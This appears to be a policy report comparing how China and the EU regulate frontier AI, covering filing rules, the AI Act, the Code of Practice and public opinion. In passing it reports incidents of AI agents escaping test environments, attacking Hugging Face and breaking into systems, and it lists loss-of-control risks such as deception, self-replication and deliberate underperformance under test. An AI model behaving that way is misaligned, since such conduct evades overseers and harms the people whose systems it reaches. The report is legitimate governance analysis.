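The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The filing duty covers only those services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, although industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes extend it to products meant only for businesses.

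A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing it. None of the measures described so far requires the laboratory to announce a large training run or to test what the model could do if misused. The gap is largest for recursive self-improvement, because a company that used a model to build its successor would be using it internally.

Even when a model goes through the filing, the process includes few questions about dangerous abilities. The 31 risks in the national standard include subversion, separatism, pornography, nine kinds of discrimination, and infringements of copyright and privacy. A model that explained how to make a bomb might fail under the entry on terrorism, but nobody has to measure whether a model can break into a computer network, copy itself or deceive its developers.

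A February 2024 technical document that preceded the national standard contained a passage telling developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, replicate or modify themselves, write malicious software or help to make biological and chemical weapons. The passage gave no further details. It was removed when the national standard was drafted three months later, and it is not in the final version. Loss of control was therefore dropped from the document that companies follow to get a product approved, even as it became more prominent in the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework.

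A set of ethics measures that several agencies issued on 20 March 2026 comes closest to a binding rule on research itself. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review that work. Certain high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need a review by outside experts. An August 2025 draft listed the research that would need expert review, including the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems, and allowed officials to add to the list as needed. An expert review could in principle stop a project before any product exists, which the filing procedure cannot do. But reviewers have to judge ethical risk in general, and the measures set no capability threshold at which they must reject a project.

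### Voluntary commitments

Chinese companies have promised to do some things the law does not require. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with government links. They promised to test their models for weaknesses and to be more open about what the models can do. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets thresholds, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. There is no legal penalty for violating either document.

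Chinese companies have done little beyond what the rules require. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states that no leading Chinese company has published a safety policy of the kind American companies follow, and that DeepSeek released its open-weight model V3.2 with no documented safety testing. DeepSeek may have tested the model without publishing the results, but outsiders, including foreign governments, would have no way to tell.

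China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presented in Paris in February 2025. The association is a network of existing universities and research institutes, and so far it has mainly represented China in talks with foreign experts. It is therefore well suited to exchanging testing methods with them, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model.

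### The "AI Plus" plan

The government is meanwhile pushing hard for wider use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is supposed to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society. ABC Color reports that more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI at the end of June 2026.

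These targets are for the use of AI, and China could meet them with models no more capable than today's, so the plan does not by itself rule out a limit on frontier development. The funding that accompanies the plan is harder to reconcile with such a limit. Shanghai's 2026 subsidies, set out in a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, help companies pay for other developers' models, but they also cover the cost of renting computing power to develop new ones. According to Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), even the July measures on human-like services encourage domestic algorithms and chips. Local officials who slowed a promising laboratory would be working against the policy their superiors are likely to judge them on.

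### Has the state ever restrained capability?

The Chinese state can remove a product from the market within days and delay a new one's release for months. In 2025, it imposed penalties mainly for failing to control content or file required paperwork, according to Mondaq's review of the year. In one case, Shanghai's regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app, because its virtual characters had produced vulgar material.

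China has probably restricted what its models say to the public but not what they can do. The tests that companies must pass do not measure dangerous abilities, so an official who blocked a model for having them would have gone well beyond the standard. Officials may still have done so, and the CAC's lists would not show it because they include only the filings it accepts.

The LessWrong post argues that the Chinese government already has the tools to make companies adopt and follow safety policies. This is convincing for products, since regulators who try out a chatbot before its release could also have someone test whether it can hack. But they would be testing the model only after the company had finished training it, and they would never see a model that the company kept for its own use.

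## What does EU law require of the developers of the most capable models?

A company that wants to sell a very large AI model in the European Union has to tell the European Commission about it, often while the model is still in training. Chinese law has no such requirement. Nearly everything else EU law requires of the developer, and every penalty for refusing to comply, applies only if the company puts a model on the European market.

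The rules are in Chapter V of the EU's AI Act and have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission enforces this chapter through its AI Office.

### Which models count

The strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for a large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could damage public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

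Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure that reliably before a model exists, so the Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must change the threshold when progress in algorithms or hardware makes that necessary, but the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still showed the 2024 figure in July 2026. When the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the choice of threshold, a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies could afford one.

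Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model meets the condition or the day the provider knows that it will. The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its articles, note that companies allocate computing power well in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons concludes that a provider should know before development ends that its model will meet the condition. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, but must show this from the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

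Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and attack. Developers of open-weight models in this class have the same duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

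Article 55 does not fix how dangerous a model may be. The Commission left that to a code of practice.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, drafted it. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) covers only models with systemic risk. A provider that signs commits to the following:

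1. Write a framework. The provider sets out how it will assess and limit risk over the model's whole life. It also plans lighter tests at chosen points during training, for instance whenever the run has used a certain amount of compute. It reviews the framework at least once a year, according to the law firm summary BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

2. Identify the risks. Providers must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Among the possible sources of loss of control, the Code lists deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI systems, which would include recursive self-improvement. China's drafters removed a similar passage from their national standard.

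3. Analyse them. The provider writes scenarios of how harm could come about, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, and allow for the possibility that it performs worse under test on purpose. Outside evaluators must take part unless the provider cannot find qualified ones or the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process.

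4. Set acceptance criteria. For each of the four risks the provider defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do now. For cyberattacks, a company might put the ability to exploit known flaws in one tier and the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided in the next. It then explains which tiers it will accept with which safeguards, and leaves a margin for error. A sample framework by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, also has a part on estimating when models will reach the higher tiers (METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025)).

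5. Decide whether to go on. Signatories may continue with the development, sale or use of a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must bring them down before proceeding. It can add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or keep it off the market, and then it assesses the risks again.

6. Report. The AI Office receives a report on the model before it goes on sale. After a serious incident, the provider has two days to send a first report if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

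The fifth step is a capability threshold that triggers a halt, the fourth of the six kinds of international limit, and no Chinese rule has an equivalent. Its weakness is that the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own model has crossed it. A company that feared losing to a competitor could set the threshold very high. The AI Office receives the framework and can question that choice, but the Code is voluntary. To punish a signatory for continuing to train a model it had judged too dangerous, the Commission would have to show that the company had breached Article 55, not just the Code.

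OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories that August. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission by other means how they do so.

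So the American companies closest to the frontier, apart from Meta, have agreed in writing to stop under certain conditions. The promise restricts them little until one of their own tests shows that a model meets those conditions.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could only ask for cooperation. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to compel it.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Use by early December 2026 |
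|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a provider | Requests since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | None reported |
| 93 | Tell a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None reported |
| 101 | Fine a provider | None |

The Commission can evaluate a model when the provider's answers to its requests are insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. An implementing act that entered into force on 10 August sets out how providers must give access to their models and how the Commission chooses outside experts. It also gives companies the right to see the file and reply before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

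The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A provider with a yearly turnover of 40 billion dollars faces at most 1.2 billion dollars, or about eleven days of revenue. The 15 million euro limit applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz* calculated in October that the maximum for OpenAI was a little under 400 million euros, based on its 2025 figures. AI companies have grown so fast that last year's turnover can be far below this year's, so the maximum fine can be well under 3% of current turnover. The Act allows fines of up to 7% for banned uses of AI, such as sorting people by their political views, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

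An order to withdraw a model could cost a company much more than a fine. But ZDFheute reported that nobody in Brussels was discussing such an order in October, and that proceedings usually take months or years. Another problem, according to Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is that a company can say it has shut down the model in question and is now using a different one.

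The Commission may also struggle to carry out its own evaluations. Earlier in 2026, Pisonero Hernández counted only 40 people working on AI safety among the AI Office's 140 staff (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). ZDFheute reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, which tests important models itself, waited months for access because the United States had briefly stopped the export. An EU official conceded that this could happen again.

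### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while other lawyers say 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients, so the Commission evidently considers them bound by the Act.

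By then OpenAI had already failed to file a report that the Act requires, after its models escaped a test in May and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission has admitted this. In May the Commission had no power to fine anyone for such a failure.

The attack on Hugging Face in July and three break-ins by Anthropic's models gave the Commission a much larger case. On 9 October it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, confirmed in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. She named no companies, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*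 (2026) reported the same day that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. At that point, it had opened no formal proceedings against either company and had found no breach.

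### What the Act leaves out

The Act exempts AI systems that a company sells, or a state uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to civilians and to an army must still comply with the Act for its civilian sales. The Act would almost certainly not cover a model that a government built only for its armed forces, however capable the model was, because national security is the responsibility of the member states.

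The research exemption is more likely to cause trouble in practice. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes at that stage. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, reads these clauses to mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that escaped from a laboratory by accident would probably not fit that definition.

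The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties cover the whole life of a model, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that it would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. These statements are consistent if the lifelong duties apply only to models that the provider eventually sells. For all other models, the official's interpretation means the law applies only once an accident happens, which is too late to prevent it. A court might also not accept that interpretation.

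A more promising argument, which people familiar with the Commission's thinking described to Bloomberg, is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument fits the wording of Article 55, which mentions risks from development. The companies would answer that Article 55 binds only providers of models that the Act covers.

Their answer would be strongest for models that a company never sells. OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume otherwise. Recital 97 gives her view its best support. It exempts a provider from its duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential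 to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for the next commercial model is arguably essential to that product. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles, as the website *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

The Act applies only to companies that make their models available in the EU, wherever they are based. A Chinese developer that offers Europeans a chatbot or lets them download an open-weight model therefore has the same duties as an American one. A Chinese developer that served only Chinese customers could train a model at a hundred times the compute threshold without informing the European Commission.

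### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers had promoted as a simplification. The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

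The Omnibus left the rules for frontier models in force. It did not raise the 10^25 threshold, remove any of the four duties in Article 55 or delay the Commission's powers, which began nine days after the Omnibus was published. It also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and banned tools for making sexualised deepfakes with effect from December 2026. The rules that the EU eased in 2026 were those for employers, police forces and manufacturers.

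### A limit on development, or on access to a market?

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a company places something on the market. The Commission's enforcement powers fit that description. It can fine a company, keep a model off the European market or have it recalled, but no article explicitly allows it to stop a training run. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and it might try to order a pause in training on that basis, but nobody has tested this and the research exemption would be an obvious defence.

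Still, the Act affects how companies develop models they mean to sell in Europe. They have to announce a large model early, guard it against theft and assess its dangers before they launch it. Companies that have signed the Code have also promised not to continue developing a model whose risks they find unacceptable. A company cannot easily train one version of a frontier model for Europe and another, with fewer precautions, for everyone else, because training is so expensive.

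But the company can escape them by giving up those customers, or by keeping its most dangerous model for its own use. Virkkunen seems to see the law the same way. In October, journalists asked her about executives who warned that AI might wipe out humanity. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she replied that this could be marketing, but that a company which thinks its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she did not say that the company should not build it.

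The Act therefore sets conditions for access to the EU market and has some effect on development. It would be least effective against recursive self-improvement, because the model that should be restrained is the one the company uses to build its successor and has no reason to sell.

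## How do the two regulatory cultures differ, and why?

Suppose a company trains a model with 5×10^25 FLOP and offers a chatbot built on it to people in Shanghai and Berlin. EU law would presume that the model poses systemic risk, because its training compute is five times the legal threshold. The Chinese filing procedure does not depend on compute, so the company would file much the same papers there even if the model were far smaller.

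### One model in two cities

If training takes 100 days at a steady pace, the company passes the EU threshold on day 20 and must notify the European Commission no later than day 34. The deadline probably falls even earlier, before training starts, because a company that has booked the computing power for such a run already knows how large it will be. The company does not have to tell Shanghai's internet regulator about the model until it wants to launch the chatbot.

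| Stage | Shanghai | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Normally no notice, perhaps an ethics review | Notice to the Commission, which can ask questions |
| Before launch | Officials try the chatbot and can withhold acceptance | The company assesses the model's dangers and needs no permission |
| Publishing the parameters | Probably outside the filing, which covers the chatbot | Counts as putting the model on the market |
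| A danger found later | Officials can take the chatbot offline within days | The Commission can order a withdrawal or recall, probably after months |
| Copies already downloaded | Out of reach | Out of reach |

A model that can break into a well-defended network unaided could pass the filing in Shanghai if it refuses every sensitive political question, because nobody there has to test it for hacking. In Europe, a company that had signed the Code of Practice would have to fix that model or hold it back, unless the company had set its own limits high enough to accept that ability. Officials in Shanghai would keep a harmless model from the public if it gave frank answers about the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, while the Commission would not object to it.

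Neither authority can see what happens to the model once people download it. Someone in Berlin could retrain it to remove its refusals, which takes very little computing power. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, that person takes over a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original compute, here about 1.7×10^25 FLOP. In Shanghai, a business that offered the altered model to the public would need to file it, but a person running it at home would not.

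Both systems also leave a gap before launch. If the company finishes training in March and launches in September, it can spend six months using the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. The Commission would know that the model existed and could ask about it, although the company would probably cite the research exemption. The Shanghai office would not know about the model, and neither authority clearly has the power to stop the work.

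### Two official doctrines

The Chinese authorities describe their aim as "coordinating development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*, 统筹发展和安全). On 15 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing puts equal emphasis on the two, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In the Party's usage, security includes the security of its own rule, which explains why officials in Shanghai would question a chatbot about politics first. It also helps explain why they leave training alone, since a model that the public cannot use spreads no forbidden opinions and may help the economy.

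The development half of the formula also covers open-weight models. In July 2026, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai called open source a vital path to inclusive AI. A week later, at a forum China hosted in Chengdu, APEC (2026) members encouraged support for open-source models with strong safeguards. Officials in Shanghai would therefore have little reason to discourage the company from publishing its parameters.

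But the formula is so broad that it could be used to justify a ban on dangerous training as easily as a subsidy for it. A foreign negotiator cannot tell from it which limits China would refuse.

The EU's approach combines three older traditions. The first is product safety law, under which manufacturers test their own goods and the authorities then monitor the market. This is why our company can launch in Berlin without permission. The second is precaution, which means acting before anyone has proved harm. The compute threshold does this by giving the company duties before anyone knows what the model can do. The third is individual rights, which is why the rules count fundamental rights among the things a model might damage and give the company a right to reply before it is fined.

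These traditions conflict over models that companies keep for their own use. Precaution would favour checking such a model during training, while product safety law applies only once a product is sold. The AI Act mostly follows product safety law. Culture is only part of the reason. The EU's treaties also give it wide powers over the internal market and leave national security to the member states, so lawyers in Brussels had good reason to treat AI as a product.

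### Do rival values explain the difference?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the best-known account of these contrasts in *Digital Empires* (2023). She calls the American model of digital regulation market-driven, the Chinese one state-driven and the European one rights-driven. In her account, the Chinese government uses technology to strengthen both the economy and its own control, while the EU regulates to protect individual rights and democracy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) outlines the three models in similar terms.

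Bradford's scheme fits the questions that each authority would ask our company, but it is less useful for predicting how hard either would press. Angela Huyue Zhang, the legal scholar who takes a relaxed view of the filing procedure, disputes the common picture of China as a strict regulator. She argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules give the public little protection and serve mainly to show the industry that the state supports it. The pace at which the regulator accepts filings supports her argument, even if she understates its power to refuse them.

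Economic interest explains the contrast at least as well as values do. Europe has few frontier developers, so the EU's strictest duties for AI models fall mostly on foreign companies. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it gave European employers and manufacturers more time to comply but left the frontier rules in place. A government guided mainly by precaution would probably not have delayed the rules for AI in medical devices by a year. China has a large AI industry to protect, which gives it a good reason not to restrict its laboratories.

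Interests can change faster than culture, which is a reason for both hope and caution about a treaty. The EU might become more lenient if it had several frontier developers of its own. A serious accident in a Chinese laboratory might persuade Beijing to regulate training.

### What the public thinks

Support for AI regulation was higher in China than in Germany in a survey Lundgren and Tallberg conducted in December 2025. As part of a seven-country study, they asked 2,036 people in China and 2,010 in Germany "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" If the regulatory models came from public values, Chinese people should care less about regulation than Europeans.

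Respondents then compared pairs of imaginary proposals and chose the one they preferred. The proposals favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and set either national or international rules. Germans clearly chose safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but too weakly to rule out chance (p = 0.072). Both groups preferred government control to company control. Germans preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones, which is a reason to doubt that the Chinese public would demand a treaty.

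Americans also put safety first, but their government stresses innovation, so public opinion can't be the main source of the three models. The proposals concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, so we can learn little from them about how people would judge a cap on training compute.

Other surveys show a much wider gap in mood. The polling company Ipsos (2026) asks people whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In Germany 37% agreed in 2026, down from 49% a year earlier. That fall erased the whole rise of the previous three years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), agreement rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 9 in China. The share of Germans whom such products made nervous also fell, from 46% to 41%, so fear does not seem to be the reason for the drop in agreement.

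For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. The survey covered nine EU states, including France, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Sweden, but not China. No more than three in ten people in any of the 25 countries studied were mainly excited about the growing use of AI. Most people trusted their own country to regulate it.

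### Why Chinese optimism is not indifference

In China, 83% of respondents told Ipsos (2026) that they were excited about AI, and 77% expected it to improve the economy. But 79% said they use AI tools even though they do not always trust them, the highest share in any of the Asia-Pacific markets Ipsos compared. If the same sample answered both questions, at least 62% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI but did not always trust AI tools.

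People in China are also more likely than Germans to be judging AI tools they use every day. Some 85% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had fundamentally changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, against 33% of Germans.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk offers a historical explanation for Chinese attitudes to AI. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost their jobs in the state sector. Many of those who kept up with the new economy grew richer, and they often said the unemployed had themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the next opportunity will be left behind for good. People who think this way might well call AI beneficial because they feel they must not miss it. The essay puts willingness to accept AI at 95% and the belief that it will replace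 jobs at 49%. In 2026, thousands of people queued to have OpenClaw, an AI agent, installed on their phones, despite repeated government warnings that it was insecure.

This is an interpretation, and the essay includes no survey that separates enthusiasm from fear of missing out. But it shows why a question about benefits cannot measure concern about risk.

How worried people seem about AI can depend on how a survey words its questions. In April 2024, researchers surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, and the Jamestown Foundation published the results. About 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. The students ranked AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the dangers of AI against each other, they put existential risk third, after surveillance and misinformation.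 About 61% thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. The respondents were elite students, surveyed two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

Censorship limits what people hear about AI's dangers and may make them careful about what they tell a pollster, and both effects could distort such results. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, used indirect questions to estimate that Chinese respondents overstated their support for the regime by up to about 25 percentage points. A chatbot's usefulness is a less sensitive subject, but AI is a national priority, so praising it is the safe answer. Agreeing that AI needs regulation is also safe, which makes the high Chinese figure in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey harder to interpret. However, fear did not silence everyone, since the students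 named surveillance as their greatest worry.

Online polling probably exaggerates the optimism further. Ipsos usually states that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and such people have gained the most from new technology.

Public worry about AI does not necessarily strengthen the case for restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 in nine countries, including China, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. People who saw greater risks in AI were more willing to see armies use it, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that some of these people consider military AI necessary because it is dangerous. A government with a frightened public might therefore feel pressure to build faster.

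### What experts think

There is much less evidence on experts. A professor from China, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), said that Chinese people they had talked to online did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese AI companies mostly wanted to make money. Interviewees described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain. The researchers call their international comparison speculative because they had little data. The professor's description of the companies may also be out of date, since Zhipu now wants its next model to train itself.

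### Who brings existential risk into policy?

In China, the people who do this are mostly senior scientists with good connections to the state. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. They convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. At these meetings, Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. The group met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025.

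In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice, they asked governments to prepare for emergencies and support research on verification, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They also proposed that developers should have to show their own authorities that a system will not cross the red lines, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains. States could close their markets to those who ignored global standards, they suggested. This would be a considerable change for the company in our example, which does not now have to convince an official in either Shanghai or Berlin that its model is incapable of such things before it launches.

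Yao went further in October 2025, when he joined Hinton and Bengio in signing the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Yao's signature shows that a prominent Chinese scientist can publicly back such a ban.

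The best-documented success of these scientists is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment traces it to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. The people who later founded it took part in international discussions, including the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and spent years building support at home.

The scientists' influence on China's rules is harder to establish. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 warned of AI that copies itself and seeks power, six months after the scientists proposed red lines on both at the Beijing meeting. But the technical document that preceded the national standard had already mentioned self-replication in February, before they met. If the scientists did persuade officials, they influenced only voluntary guidance for companies.

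Chinese media do cover such concerns. MIRI, an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collects Chinese experts' warnings about human extinction in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). For *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (November 2026), the state-run Global Times interviewed Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the AI safety company Fangcun AI. He said that some models had already shown they could attack autonomously, and that fixing flaws after a system is developed was increasingly inadequate. His company stands to gain from stricter testing, but he identified the same weakness that the example of our company shows.

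The government is less welcoming when the warning comes from an American company. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that Guo condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay. But the next day he called for safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. Chinese scientists probably have more room to discuss extinction when they present it as a reason for cooperation than when they appear to support an American case for staying ahead of China.

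European scientists have had a more direct part in writing the rules. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna and Bengio, who is Canadian, helped to write the Code of Practice's chapter on safety, which covers loss of control. There is no record of a Chinese scientist playing a comparable role. Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute had earlier helped by lobbying for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt to frontier development, but there is no sign that it has changed a European law.

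Some in Brussels also listen to European sceptics. In November 2025, a group of scientists asked von der Leyen to retract her claim that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, which they considered industry hype. Virkkunen seems to share some of their doubts, as she has remarked that extinction warnings could be marketing.

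## What do the EU's institutions want, and who can sign for Europe?

Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, wants an international agreement on AI safety, though she may suspect that some extinction warnings are marketing. At the end of September 2026 she told a conference in Brussels that the EU would keep pushing for such an agreement, although Washington had publicly rejected international regulation, the Armenian news site mitk.am reported. She argued that well-designed rules help innovation because they lead people to trust the technology. She said the EU will go on applying its own law until there is an agreement.

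Virkkunen could not sign such an agreement herself. The Commission proposes EU laws and usually negotiates treaties, but the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, decides whether to sign them. The directly elected European Parliament can veto most treaties. The European Council is a separate body, where the 27 national leaders meet under its president, António Costa. It sets the EU's general direction but does not pass laws.

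### The Commission

In her State of the Union address of 13 September 2023, three years before she called for a slowdown, Ursula von der Leyen told Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She was quoting a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which Hinton, Altman and hundreds of others had signed that May. Her proposal was much milder than the warning. She wanted an international panel of experts, modelled on the one that assesses climate science, to advise governments on the risks and benefits of AI.

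In her address of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen concentrated on hacking and on models that help to build more capable versions of themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, she cited AI agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code as an early sign of worse to come. She committed the EU to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on verification, early warning, AI security and the evaluation of advanced models.

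Evaluation and early warning correspond to the two mildest kinds of limit, common testing and shared incident reports. Verification could lead to stricter limits, since inspectors would need much the same methods to check a compute cap or a halt. But von der Leyen did not propose a cap, a halt or a ban. She left the slowdown to the companies, offered to support it, and gave no date for the meeting she would invite them to.

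A State of the Union address sets out priorities and has no legal force. The EU treaties do not require one, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. The practice comes from a 2010 agreement between the Commission and Parliament. Two weeks later, Virkkunen went further in one respect by speaking of agreements between states, but she did not say what an agreement should forbid. The week before, according to mitk.am, the EU had offered its support to an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to oversee AI safety.

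The Commission can favour a slowdown without giving up much. Von der Leyen argued that Europe could come out ahead by using AI in factories, hospitals and energy grids, even if others build the leading models. But in the same speech she asked for more computing power and for European AI capabilities to protect national security. Those aims would be hard to combine with a strict cap on training compute, unless the cap were high enough to let European developers catch up.

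### The European Parliament

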